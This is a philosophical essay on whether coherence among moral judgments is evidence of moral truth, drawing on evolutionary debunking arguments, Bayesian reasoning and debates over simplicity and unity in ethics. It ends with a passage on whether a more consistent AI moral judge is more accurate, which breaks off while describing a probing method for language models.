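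Realists could say instead that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Street calls this the tracking account, and she prefers a biological explanation. People who judged that they should help those who had helped them were more likely to return favours, which helped them to survive and have children whether or not the judgment was true. On this view, the judgment prompted useful behaviour, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Street argues that this explanation is simpler and clearer than the tracking account, and that it explains more about why people make the judgments they do.

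In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo restates arguments like Street's in terms of probability, comparing a moral intuition to a medical test result. He uses intuitions instead of beliefs because treating a belief as evidence for itself seems to count the same support twice. By the same reasoning, Maya should count her first reactions to cases, rather than her confidence after weighing them, as the reports.

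In Yeo's example, a person starts out 50 per cent confident in a moral claim. She thinks she would have the intuition that it is true with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, so having the intuition raises her confidence to 90 per cent. Street then convinces her that evolution would have given her the intuition with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is now 1 instead of 9, so her confidence should return to 50 per cent. Yeo points out that such arguments affect only people who had given their intuitions too much weight, and that they show that confidence should fall, but not that it should fall below any particular level.

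Street argues that realists who see no relation between evolution and moral truth must accept that most of our moral judgments are probably false. She finds that result far-fetched and counts it against realism. Chappell's reply to the lottery analogy applies here too, since the result depends on initially giving all possible moral outlooks similar probabilities. But Street's argument can undermine the appeal to coherence without this assumption. If Maya's judgments are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of one, their coherence doesn't change the probability of any claim, whether it started at 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

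Street doubts that centuries of reflection have corrected for evolution's influence on moral beliefs. She argues that people can assess their values only by relying on other values, so if evolution has distorted all of them, reflection uses some distorted judgments to correct others.

### What evolution could have got right

Many realists reply that evolution favoured cooperation and that cooperation is morally important. Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, sets out a version that draws on Richard Joyce's account of how morality evolved. Selection favoured altruism and mutual help among our primate ancestors, and these dispositions led people to form norms and condemn anyone who broke them. If moral truth is closely connected with what enables people to live together, this history explains how we acquired at least some true moral beliefs,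 even if moral facts never caused anything.

The obvious objection is that this is circular, because the realist uses the belief that cooperation matters to defend the process that produced it. Hayward answers that we do much the same with eyesight. Evolution can explain the reliability of human vision only if the world contains roughly the things we seem to see. The explanation would fail if we were brains in vats, but we don't have to rule that out before trusting our eyes.

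Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, separates two arguments in Street's work. He thinks realists can fairly easily answer the one that depends on evolution. The other raises the old problem of how to justify our most basic ways of forming beliefs without relying on them. He argues that evolution adds little to that problem and that Street's own constructivism does not escape it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid assuming any moral claim. He argues that if a certain claim about values is true, realists can deny that evolution tracked the truth without becoming sceptics, and if it is false, they can accept Street's other option. He concludes that either way, her dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge.

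These replies may justify a realist in continuing to believe that cooperation matters, but they don't make the belief evidence that it does. Evolution would have led people to value cooperation whether or not it was morally important, so the belief's likelihood ratio is still one.

However, assuming that cooperation matters gives credibility to other judgments. People are quick to notice cheating, so if cheating is wrong because it undermines cooperation, their condemnation of a particular act is some evidence that the act is wrong. Suppose that if cooperation matters, people condemn a wrong act with probability 0.6 and a permissible one with probability 0.2. If it doesn't matter, they condemn either with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the act is equally likely to be wrong whether or not cooperation matters. The weight Maya should give someone's verdict then depends on how confident she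 already is that cooperation matters.

| Maya's confidence that cooperation matters | Likelihood ratio of a verdict against an act |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |

Coherence among such verdicts can't confirm the assumption that gives them their weight, because evolution would have produced the same pattern of praise and blame even if that assumption were false. Intelligent descendants of lions could defend killing other males' young in the same way, by saying that selection favoured it and that it is in fact morally important. The comparison with eyesight helps the realist less here, because people can't check a moral starting point the way they can check their eyesight by touch.

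### A mixture of truth and error

Hayward accepts the realist's reply but thinks it supports only limited optimism. He assumes, as the realist does, that the moral truth is roughly what we take it to be. By that standard, evolution must often have favoured the wrong attitudes. Favouring relatives at everyone else's expense would have helped our ancestors reproduce, and a commitment to global justice would have held them back. Many of them in fact saw nothing wrong with nepotism. Unless something has since pushed us towards the truth, we should expect to have inherited moral errors.

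Culture can explain why people now care about global justice, but Hayward sees no reason to think culture is a reliable moral guide. He cites Barkhausen's argument that cultures tend to keep norms that benefit the parties involved, so very different norms can succeed depending on who those parties are and what they need. Norms and dispositions can also spread because they come with useful ones, just as evolution may have favoured the polar bear's heavy coat for its warmth and not its weight. Our concern for strangers could have spread this way, which would explain why we have it without giving us any reason to think it correct.

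According to Hayward, plausibility is a better guide to truth in mathematics than in ethics. It is easy to see how true beliefs about numbers could have helped our ancestors, and hard to think of false ones that would have. Most mathematical errors come from guesswork, bad memory or poor teaching, so a mathematical claim that still seems plausible on direct examination is more likely than average to be true. False moral beliefs, however, were often useful. A reliable sense of moral plausibility would have made them less useful by exposing them as false, so evolution is unlikely to have provided one. Hayward doubts, for example, that a medieval samurai could have improved his outlook by keeping only the moral beliefs that seemed most plausible to him, since he might have kept those about honour and discarded the correct ones about altruism.

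Hayward's conclusion is much less damaging to coherence than Street's. If judgments on yes-or-no questions are right 60 per cent of the time, and both answers start out equally likely, each judgment has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Agreement among such judgments can be strong evidence.

But an average can hide large differences. Suppose people are right 90 per cent of the time about cheating and 30 per cent of the time about what they owe to outsiders. If they face equal numbers of both questions, they are right 60 per cent of the time overall. Someone who applied this average to every judgment would think that five independent judgments in agreement were 88 per cent likely to be right. But agreeing judgments about outsiders would be right only about 1 per cent of the time. Coherence would make people more confident in their false beliefs as well as their true ones, and Hayward's argument suggests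 that they could not reliably tell the two apart by how plausible they seemed.

### Many judgments from one source

Even if each of Maya's judgments is credible on its own, she may be counting the same evidence several times. Suppose her parents taught her never to hurt an animal that can look her in the eye, and she now condemns hurting dogs, pigs, horses, cows and sheep. All five judgments support a principle against causing animals pain, but they may all come from that one lesson, so they may not be five independent pieces of evidence.

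The table shows how much this matters for a claim with a prior probability of 0.30. Each judgment has a 0.6 probability of supporting the claim if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so a single supporting judgment has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Any common source has the same reliability.

| How the judgments arose | Probability after 5 judgments | Probability after 20 judgments |
|---|---|---|
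| Independently | 0.76 | Over 0.99 |
| Each has an even chance of repeating a common source | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| All repeat a common source | 0.39 | 0.39 |

In the last row, Maya's judgments provide exactly as much evidence as her parents' lesson. If the lesson had a likelihood ratio of one, they would provide none. The middle row is probably closer to real life, since few people get their whole outlook from one source and never think for themselves. Nobody knows how large the common part is, and it may vary by subject.

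A shared cause can also produce coherence directly. A child who learns a single well-organised religious doctrine will probably grow up with coherent moral beliefs whether the doctrine is true or false, so their coherence is mainly evidence that she was taught thoroughly.

Asking other people helps only if their judgments have different causes from Maya's. Her brother had the same parents, and her neighbours grew up in the same culture. People from the other side of the world may share neither, but they share her evolved psychology, which Street uses to explain the judgments common to nearly all cultures. Knight proposes that people who seek reflective equilibrium should look for experiences that offset their own background. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. This could give him some judgments that his upbringing did not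 produce, but he would still have the same evolved psychology as other people.

### Agreement between moral traditions

Suppose evolution leads nine in ten moral traditions to teach that parents should favour their own children, and would do so whether or not this is true. Agreement among a hundred traditions would then be no evidence for the claim, even if the traditions had never been in contact.

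Another problem is that traditions that have been in contact may not have reached agreement independently. In his later work, Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which Kantians, followers of John Stuart Mill and religious believers could all endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. According to Daniels, such a consensus is possible partly because groups that live together under democratic institutions gradually adapt their doctrines to those institutions. This kind of agreement may make a society more stable, as Rawls wanted, but it is weak evidence for the principles because the same institutions influenced all the groups.

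Agreement between moral traditions is better evidence when they developed separately and neither evolution nor similar circumstances would have led them to agree anyway. Agreement on a specific view is also stronger evidence, as when two witnesses independently remember a green hat. So is agreement on a view that goes against its supporters' interests, because self-interest cannot explain why they all hold it.

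Suppose the claim that the suffering of distant strangers matters as much as the suffering of neighbours starts with a probability of 0.30. Suppose also that a tradition would come to teach this claim with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. If two traditions reached the claim independently, their agreement would raise its probability to 0.87.

The realist still has to explain why the teaching would be more common if it were true. Even if the teaching was no use to our ancestors, something other than its truth could have produced it. For instance, a general capacity for sympathy might have evolved because it helped people cooperate with their neighbours, and might then have led thinkers in both traditions to extend their concern to strangers. If this would have happened just as often had the claim been false, the probability would stay at 0.30. A realist may answer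 that sympathy is how people recognise that suffering matters. This is reasonable, but it assumes that sympathy has some reliability before any traditions agree.

### Coherence found and coherence produced

Police keep witnesses apart because witnesses who confer can make their stories match. People who use reflective equilibrium similarly revise their verdicts and principles to fit each other. The independence condition therefore implies that the resulting agreement counts for less than agreement among judgments that were formed separately and not revised to fit.

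Suppose Maya considers five cases that bear on a principle with a prior probability of 0.30. Each verdict she reaches has a 0.6 probability of supporting the principle if the principle is true and 0.4 if it is false, and the verdicts are independent. Three support the principle and two count against it. The two opposing verdicts cancel out two of the supporting ones, which leaves a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a probability of 0.39. She then decides that the two opposing verdicts were mistakes and reverses them. If she now counts all five verdicts in favour, the probability rises to 0.76, although she has learned nothing new.

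An observer who saw only the five final verdicts but knew that Maya always sides with the majority could infer that at least three of the original verdicts supported the principle. The observer should then give the principle a probability of 0.48.

Maya may still have been right to revise. If the principle is true and gives the correct verdict in every case, she has corrected two errors. If the three verdicts that fitted the principle were credible, they gave her some reason to think so. Making her beliefs cohere can therefore make them more accurate by making better use of the evidence in her original judgments. But she would be wrong to treat the resulting coherence as further evidence.

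According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on reflective equilibrium, Catherine Elgin requires coherence to rest on initial commitments that are independently motivated, because the elements of a system might otherwise support each other only through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". She presumes in favour of initial judgments but allows people to give them up for good reasons.

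Michael DePaul gives them no such priority. He thinks that reflection can rightly lead to something like a conversion, in which a person comes to see the moral world as Marx or Nietzsche did and abandons much of what she believed before. This may well be an improvement in some cases. If new experiences have made her a better judge, her new verdicts are new evidence. But if she reaches them by applying Marx's theory to one case after another, those verdicts all come from the theory, so their agreement with it does not confirm it.

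The dispute over Daniels's independence constraint concerns a similar danger. Daniels required background theories to rest partly on judgments other than those that support the moral principles. D. W. Haslett objected that people could meet this requirement artificially, by holding back some judgments at first and using them later to support the background theories. Knight replies that the constraint forbids using a judgment in both roles, and so prevents double-counting. DePaul considers the constraint unnecessary, because anyone who deliberately made up background beliefs to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method. But Maya can reverse her two verdicts sincerely and still be following the method. The constraint stops her from using one judgment twice, but not from changing a judgment to fit a principle and then counting it in the principle's favour.

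How much she had to revise therefore matters. If she can make any starting point coherent by changing enough of it, she would have reached coherence whether or not her outlook was true, so reaching it is no evidence that the outlook is true. Coherence reached with few changes is more informative, provided her judgments didn't all come from one source. It would help her to keep a record of her first reactions, as the police keep witnesses' original statements.

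Maya could also test her principle on new cases. Critics of Daniels have suggested that a large enough number of cases will expose principles that fit our judgments only by accident. This works only if the principle doesn't influence how she judges the new cases, which is hard to avoid when she already accepts it. Alice Baderin suggests that philosophers should consult the public's judgments about particular cases, partly because philosophers can hardly judge cases independently of their principles. If people who had never heard of Maya's principle gave the verdicts it predicts, this coherence would not come from their fitting their judgments to the principle. It would show that the principle captures something that influences many people's judgments, though that could be an evolved bias they share with Maya.

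## Must the moral truth itself be coherent?

Seeking coherence among moral beliefs leads towards the truth only if the moral truth is coherent in the same sense. When Maya gives up credible judgments because they don't fit her principle, she may be correcting errors. But if the moral facts are irregular, some of those judgments may have been true, and the cases they were about may be exceptions to her principle.

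### Three grades of coherence

The moral truth could be coherent to different degrees:

- No contradictions: no moral claim is true together with its denial.
- No unresolved conflicts: when some reasons favour an act and others count against it, there is always an overall answer about whether to do it.
- Unity: a few principles explain all the other moral truths.

Suppose Maya has promised to eat whatever her grandmother cooks, and her grandmother serves pork. The promise is a reason to eat it and the pig's suffering is a reason not to. Both reasons can exist, but eating the pork can't be both better and worse than refusing it, all things considered. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) rules out any pair of claims that conflict in this way.

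If one of Maya's reasons outweighs the other, the conflict has a resolution, but some conflicts may have none. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who has a duty to join the French Resistance and an equally strong duty to stay and look after his mother. If both duties bind him fully, he will do wrong whatever he chooses.

Moral conflicts can be resolvable even if morality lacks unity. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that no deeper principle unites the several basic kinds of duty, such as keeping promises and returning kindness. One duty can still outweigh another in a particular case. Nor does a single principle guarantee that every conflict has a resolution. Sayre-McCord (1985) points out in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* that a theory that demanded only that people keep their promises would give conflicting instructions to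 someone who had made two incompatible promises. An argument for one grade of coherence therefore may not support the others.

### Why the truth might be untidy

Hayward directs his argument at non-naturalist realists, who hold that moral facts are not part of the natural world and do not cause anything. He argues that people start with a mixture of true and false moral beliefs, then asks whether reflection could separate them. He agrees that removing contradictions would help, but he thinks moral beliefs seldom contradict one another.

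Someone who believes only that there is always a reason to do the most good might conclude that there is a reason to tell a useful lie and no reason against it. That conclusion contradicts the belief that there is always a reason not to lie, so someone who holds both beliefs will conclude instead that there are reasons for and against the lie. Adding a premise often cancels a conclusion in reasoning about what to do, though it never does in ordinary deduction.

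Moral beliefs contradict each other when one denies that a certain kind of reason exists. If there is never any reason to lie, there can't always be a reason to do the most good, because lying sometimes does the most good. Hayward thinks few of the beliefs we inherited from evolution and culture are this sweeping. Even people who think lying is always wrong usually admit that there can be a reason to lie. Removing contradictions would therefore leave most of our errors in place.

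This is convincing for beliefs about reasons, but people also reach overall verdicts, and those contradict each other more easily. Maya's first four beliefs implied both that eating pork was wrong and that it was not. She could have avoided the contradiction by weakening her principle, so that an animal's pain was only a reason against eating meat. But she could not have decided whether to eat pork from the weaker principle alone.

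Hayward then argues that the realist's idea of moral truth allows for conflict and disorder. On that idea, a moral claim is true if it corresponds to a moral fact, and the moral facts can be anything at all. Liberty may matter even though insisting on it looks bad from the standpoint of equality. Favouring one's own children may be good, yet regrettable from the standpoint of justice. There may be many independent goods, and some moral questions may have no answer.

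A realist could insist that the moral truth must be tidy. Hayward replies that this is one more belief about morality, and that we have no reason to think it more reliable than the beliefs it would overturn. If Maya has a hundred untidy moral beliefs and also believes that morality is tidy, the simplest way for her to become consistent is to drop the belief that morality is tidy. He concludes that, for non-naturalists, philosophers' moral systems are no more likely to be true than views based on tradition or instinct.

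The number of beliefs Maya would have to give up should not decide the matter, since one well-supported belief can outweigh a hundred weak ones. Hayward's premises also don't establish his conclusion. He shows that a realist can't rule out an untidy moral truth in advance, but coherence can be evidence even so. It is evidence if a tidy truth is more probable than an untidy one, given the judgments people make, though the realist still needs to argue that it is more probable.

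### A coherent truth and a false theory

Sayre-McCord assumes that the correct moral theory is coherent and argues that the coherent theories people actually construct are almost certainly wrong. His definition of coherence is stricter than the one used so far. A coherent theory must meet three conditions:

- Consistency: its principles never give conflicting instructions, even in principle.
- Connectedness: a chain of justification links each principle to all the others.
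- Completeness: it answers every moral question that it recognises as legitimate.

These conditions concern only how the principles relate to one another. A theory could meet them without agreeing with a single judgment that anyone finds plausible. Utilitarianism is Sayre-McCord's clearest example of a coherent theory, because its one basic principle settles every conflict, justifies every lesser rule and answers every question. He argues that a theory with several basic principles can't be coherent in any interesting way, because it needs a rule for ranking them when they conflict. If that rule doesn't justify the principles, the theory is not connected. If it does, the rule is the theory's only basic principle.

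His argument runs as follows:

1. Any moral theory we construct will differ somewhere from the correct one.
2. Two different coherent theories of the same subject are incompatible. Each answers every question, so somewhere they must give different answers, or different reasons for the same answer.
3. The correct theory is coherent.
4. So any coherent theory we construct is incompatible with the correct one.

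A theory that is merely consistent can leave questions open, but what it does say may still be true. Sayre-McCord therefore recommends coherence as an ideal, but requires only that the theories people use in the meantime be consistent. He compares this to the study of light when there was evidence both that it was a wave and that it was made of particles. Requiring coherence would have forced physicists to adopt one theory although neither explained everything, whereas requiring consistency would only have made them limit the claims of each theory until the two were compatible.

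This argument depends mainly on completeness. Suppose a theory answers 1,000 moral questions, and each answer independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is about one in 23,000. A more cautious theory that answers only 100 of the questions, with the same accuracy, has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. But the complete theory can be expected to get 990 answers right, while the cautious one leaves 900 of the questions unanswered.

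Sayre-McCord has therefore shown that nobody should expect a complete moral theory to be entirely correct, but not that coherence makes the theory's answers less accurate. He allows that the argument might not apply to a theory with a very limited scope.

But unity is also dangerous, because if a theory derives everything from one false principle, all its explanations are wrong. If utilitarianism's principle is false, for example, a utilitarian who condemns murder might have the right verdict for the wrong reason, and the same principle could mislead her in a new case.

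### Treating like cases alike

Almost everyone accepts one constraint on the moral truth, which is that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Philosophers express this by saying that moral facts supervene on other facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement could not be right if it were exactly like this one in the sum taken, the trust betrayed, the consequences and every other non-moral respect.

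Henry Sidgwick thought that the physical world might contain an arbitrary element that we have to accept, but that in matters of right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation". If he was right, moral truth is more constrained than Hayward suggests. A person who judges two identical cases differently has made a mistake, even if the two judgments, taken alone, don't contradict each other.

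The requirement therefore extends the first grade of coherence from single cases to pairs. It is most useful when two descriptions clearly refer to the same situation, as in experiments on framing. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, adds that the features that make an act right or wrong must not involve a particular person, time or place, so if it is wrong for Maya to eat pork, it can't be wrong just because she is Maya.

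But any two real cases differ in some way, and the requirement does not specify which differences matter. Maya would satisfy it by saying that eating pigs is fine, unlike eating dogs, because pigs have flat snouts. She would only have to say the same about any other animal that was like a pig in every respect.

The requirement also doesn't show that a few principles explain the moral truth. Particularists think that exceptions to moral principles are so common that principles are too crude a guide. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a popular argument against them rests on this requirement. The argument is that if moral facts depend on other facts, there must be true principles connecting them. But such a "principle" might be an endless list of complete descriptions of situations, each with a verdict attached. The list would always give like cases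 like verdicts without explaining any of them.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have argued that the pattern can't be so complicated, because ordinary speakers have to be able to learn it. This is a good reason to think that people's use of the word "wrong" follows a learnable pattern, but a weaker reason to think that the moral facts do, if those facts are independent of what people believe. A pattern can also be learnable without being simple. People learn to recognise their friends' faces, for example, though few could state a rule for doing so.

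### Simplicity as evidence

Scientists often prefer theories that explain a great deal with few assumptions, and the success of science seems to be a reason to trust simple theories elsewhere. Hayward objects that, even in science, philosophers disagree about why simplicity matters. Isaac Levi thinks that simple theories are less likely to be true but more worth believing for other reasons. Elliott Sober defends simplicity as a guide to truth, but only where certain background assumptions hold. The successes of science may support those assumptions in science, but Hayward sees no reason to extend them to ethics. Huemer also argued in 2009 that scientists' reasons for preferring simple theories do not apply in philosophy, while Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, argues that they do.

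Zhao offers realists an argument that does not depend on the record of science. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because one shared cause makes the match much more probable than two separate causes would. Zhao takes this reasoning from Sober and Hans Reichenbach and applies it to moral facts, such as that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are wrong. If these are separate duties, any combination of them could have held, but far fewer combinations were possible if acts are wrong because of a single feature, such as causing suffering. A single feature that fits the actual combination therefore makes that combination more probable than separate duties would.

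Suppose Maya considers ten kinds of act. On the pluralist view, there are many separate duties, and each kind of act is as likely to be wrong as not, which allows 1,024 combinations. She gives this view a probability of one half and divides the rest equally among eight simple theories, each of which settles all ten cases. Each simple theory then has odds of 1 to 8, or 0.125, relative to pluralism. She now makes an independent judgment about each kind of act. A judgment that agrees with a simple theory multiplies its odds by twice her probability of judging correctly, and one that conflicts with it multiplies them by twice her probability of error.

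| Judgments that conflict with the simple theory | Odds if she is right 90 per cent of the time | Odds if she is right 60 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

If Maya is a good judge, a simple theory can contradict one of her ten judgments and still be more probable than pluralism. A realist may then be right to overrule a judgment for the sake of simplicity.

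Zhao says realists who distrust ordinary moral judgments should be more open to simple theories that overturn many of them. The table only partly supports this. When three of Maya's ten judgments conflict with the theory, the theory is more probable if she is a poor judge than if she is a good one. But a poor judge's agreement is also weak evidence, so if she is a poor judge, even a theory that fits all ten judgments remains less probable than pluralism.

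The argument also depends on which theories Maya considers. She allowed only eight features that might make acts wrong. For each of the 1,024 combinations, someone could invent a feature that fits it, such as "being either an injury or a broken promise". If she had taken all these features equally seriously, the single-feature view would have allowed as many combinations as pluralism and would have gained nothing. She left them out because they seemed artificial, so she had already assumed that morality is more likely to depend on natural features than on artificial ones.

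Her judgments might also share a cause that lies in her own psychology rather than in the moral facts. If sympathy leads her to condemn everything that causes suffering, her judgments will fit one principle whether or not the moral facts do. Their coherence would then be evidence that they have a common cause but not that they are true, just as identical essays suggest that the students had something in common but not that what they wrote is true.

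Zhao does not claim that every realist should prefer simple theories. Ross thought some duties were self-evident and warned against "a hastily reached simplicity". Someone as sure of ordinary moral judgments as Ross was should keep them and accept a more complicated theory. Realists who regard morality as part of the natural world may have more reason to expect simplicity than those who regard it as separate.

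Simplicity may also help in a more modest way, by preventing what statisticians call overfitting. A theory with a special exception for every odd judgment will reproduce whatever mistakes those judgments contain. The chapter *Moral Theory* warns against both overfitting and underfitting moral intuitions, but it lists coherence and unifying power as virtues, not simplicity in itself. A theory that avoids overfitting may predict new judgments better, but it will be closer to the truth only if the judgments were tracking the truth to begin with.

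### Arguments for unity

Shelly Kagan rejects what he calls dangling distinctions, which people treat as morally important although no more general principle explains why they are. A slaveholder might find that his judgments about whom he must help depend on skin colour, but Kagan observes that finding this distinction does not justify it. He uses the same standard to attack the view that harming someone is worse than allowing the same harm to happen. By this standard, Maya should also be suspicious of the unexplained distinction she once drew between pigs and dogs.

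Zhao replies that people accept many such distinctions even after reflection. Most think someone who drowns an innocent person is worse than someone who lets a person drown, and may be more confident of this than of any general ban on unexplained distinctions. Explanations also have to stop somewhere, as Kagan admits. His own theory rests on an unexplained difference between doing the most good and failing to do it. If one basic distinction is acceptable, he needs a reason to think several are not, and that reason would probably be a preference for simplicity.

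The slaveholder's distinction is suspicious partly because it served the interests of those who drew it. When we can't explain a moral distinction, we have good reason to check whether it arose in the same way. If it didn't, the distinction may be basic, with no further explanation.

Parfit argued that what he considered the best versions of three rival moral theories recommend the same principles, so that the three schools are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Baumann (2021), in *In Search of the Trinity*, reconstructs the argument from *On What Matters* (2011). The Kantian version recommends principles that everyone could rationally will, the consequentialist version recommends principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best, and the contractualist version recommends principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to Hayward, Parfit also thought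 that it would be a tragedy if no single principle captured all of morality, to which Hayward answers that the truth can be unpleasant.

Baumann grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it vindicates realism. The theories would give the same verdicts about which acts are wrong but different explanations of why. If all three explained the verdicts equally well, we could not tell from the verdicts which explanation was true. Parfit also combined the three into a Triple Theory, on which an act is wrong just when a principle that passes all three theories' tests forbids it. Baumann objects that this does not reconcile the schools, because most of their members would have to give up their own explanation of what makes acts wrong.

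In *Parfit's 'Triple Theory'*, McNaughton and Rawling (2014) doubt that the agreement is strong evidence. The further Parfit moves from the usual versions of the theories, the less their agreement supports them, since he has modified them to agree. If three schools had reached the same verdicts without such changes, and from credible and independent starting points, a realist would have some reason to trust those verdicts. Even then, the agreement would not show that one principle explains them all.

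Swinburne is more optimistic. He thinks a moral system is probably true to the extent that it has few simple principles, implies many recognisably true beliefs about particular kinds of act, and implies no recognisably false ones. In his example, John and Mary each list cases in which they think killing is permissible, including self-defence, war and execution for murder. John's list also includes duels over insults. Mary proposes the simpler principle that killing is wrong except to prevent further killing or when a court orders it as punishment for killing. John may then come to see his exception for duels as arbitrary.

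A still simpler principle would allow killing only to prevent another killing, which would rule out capital punishment. Swinburne says that John and Mary may rationally reject this principle if they believe strongly enough in capital punishment. A ban on all killing would be even simpler. Each principle in this series is simpler than the last, so something other than simplicity has to determine where to stop. For Swinburne it is the strength of people's convictions, which a realist can rely on only if stronger convictions are more likely to be true.

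Swinburne defends his method by comparing it to the way philosophers analyse concepts. They proposed a simple definition of what it is to remember doing something, tested it against examples of how people use the word, and revised it. He thinks basic moral principles are also true because of what moral words mean. He expects that if communities learned about each other's views and reflected for long enough, nearly all of them would accept the same principles. They already share some "moral fixed points", such as the principle that it is wrong to torture people merely for causing inconvenience. If they never agreed, he says, "morally good" would have two or more senses.

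Swinburne defines moral goodness partly by what ideal reflection would show to be probable, which would connect coherence closely with moral truth. Realists who think that moral truth is independent of reflection cannot accept that definition, because on their view everyone might reflect for centuries, agree on a simple system, and still be wrong.

### Whether wanting coherence counts against realism

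Hayward thinks our preference for coherent moral outlooks makes more sense if realism is false. A simple outlook makes it easier to decide what to do, and one without conflicts spares people guilt and anxiety. Pragmatists, who see ethics as a tool for meeting human needs, can explain why these benefits matter. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes such as approval, so they can explain why people reject theories they find unpleasant. Constructivists who define moral truth by reflection do not have to explain why coherence leads to that truth.

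Zhao doubts that expressivists and other anti-realists can justify the preference for simple moral theories. Most people already make everyday moral judgments quickly and easily, while utilitarianism, though simple, can require enormous calculations. Even if a simple theory were easier to use, it is unclear how many convictions a person should give up for the convenience. A realist can weigh simplicity against fit with those convictions by asking how each affects the probability that a theory is true, but an anti-realist has no such common measure. A taste for order is also a poor reason to condemn other people. In Zhao's view, someone who loves simple principles should not impose them on people who don't, just as someone who would rather watch a film shouldn't insist on it when everyone else wants to go to the park.

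Expressivists cannot easily explain even the requirement to treat like cases alike. R. M. Hare thought we need consistent judgments to teach our standards to others, and Simon Blackburn thought we need them to guide decisions. Critics quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that these purposes require consistency only in situations fairly similar to real ones, whereas the requirement covers every possible case.

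Zhao's argument does not count against constructivism, because he classifies any view that accepts genuine moral truths as realist, even if those truths depend on our minds. Constructivists can still say that they explain the value of coherence better than other realists do. But that is an advantage only if coherence leads to moral truth, which is the point in dispute.

A preference for coherence may show only that coherence is useful. Walkers prefer clear maps, but that doesn't mean the landscape depends on their preferences. Sayre-McCord similarly allows that a simple public theory may be the best basis for political cooperation, but holds that moral theorists should also try to get the moral facts right. Realists still have reason to be cautious about the preference, because if Maya would find a tidy outlook attractive whether or not the moral truth was tidy, her attraction to it is no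 evidence that it is true.

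## Is a more consistent AI judge a more accurate one?

Maya could stop tidying her own outlook and put her questions to an AI judge, a system that gives verdicts on moral questions. If the system contradicts itself less than people do, a realist might argue as follows:

1. When someone gives opposite answers to the same moral question, at least one of the answers is wrong.
2. This AI judge gives opposite answers less often than people do.
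3. So it is more often right than people are.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because how often a judge reverses itself sets only a minimum on how often it is wrong. The realist needs further premises:

- People and the AI judge took comparable tests, and both versions of each question had the same correct answer.
- The AI judge's steady errors, the ones it makes every time, don't cancel the advantage it gains by not wavering.
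- If its consistency is meant to be evidence that its steady errors are small, accurate AI judges are more likely to be consistent than inaccurate ones.

### Steady errors and wavering

Suppose that the correct rating for some act is 5, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 10 (monstrous). Ben rates it 4 on half his days and 8 on the other half. His average is 6, so his bias, the distance from his average to the correct rating, is 1. Both of his ratings are 2 away from his average, so his variance, the average squared distance from his own average, is 4. An AI judge rates the act 8 every time, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. The expected squared error of any judge is

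expected squared error = bias² + variance

Ben: 1² + 4 = 5

AI judge: 3² + 0 = 9

A judge with no variance is more accurate than Ben only if its bias is below about 2.2. Maya can't find out whether it is by repeating a question, because that measures only variance. A group of people is harder to beat than Ben alone. If 100 people had his bias and variance, and their ratings varied independently, the expected error of their average rating would be 1 + 4/100, or 1.04.

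Reducing a judge's variance always makes it more accurate if its bias stays the same. Ben could average his ratings from four independent days, which would cut his variance to 1 and his error to 2. The operators of an AI judge can likewise average its ratings from several runs.

Voting on yes-or-no questions carries more risk. Taking the majority of three answers made a good judge more accurate but a bad judge less so, and more votes strengthen both effects. If an AI judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each run, the majority of 11 independent runs will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If its chance is 40 per cent, the majority will be right about 25 per cent of the time. In both cases, the chance that it answers the same question differently a second time falls from 48 to 37 per cent.

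If three quarters of the questions on a test are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, voting raises overall accuracy from 55 to 63 per cent, although it makes the judge less accurate on the second kind.

The harm comes from reducing a split among runs to a single verdict. The judge could instead report the share of runs that gave each answer as its confidence in that answer. The table shows the expected squared error for a true claim.

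| Chance of a correct answer on each run | One run | Majority of 11 runs | Share of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 40 per cent | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Reporting the share gives a lower error than voting in both rows. In the second row, though, its error is still above 0.25, the error of a judge that always reported 50 per cent.

### Searching for truth by its consistency

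Researchers can most easily test whether greater consistency goes with greater accuracy on questions whose answers they already know. Most of their tests use language models, programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict how it continues.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to look for knowledge inside such models. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features of a model are likely to obey. Their method has four steps:

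1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Feed both versions to the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing them.
3. Use a simple formula, called a probe, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true.
4. Adjust the probe until the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0.

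The probe is adjusted to minimise

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

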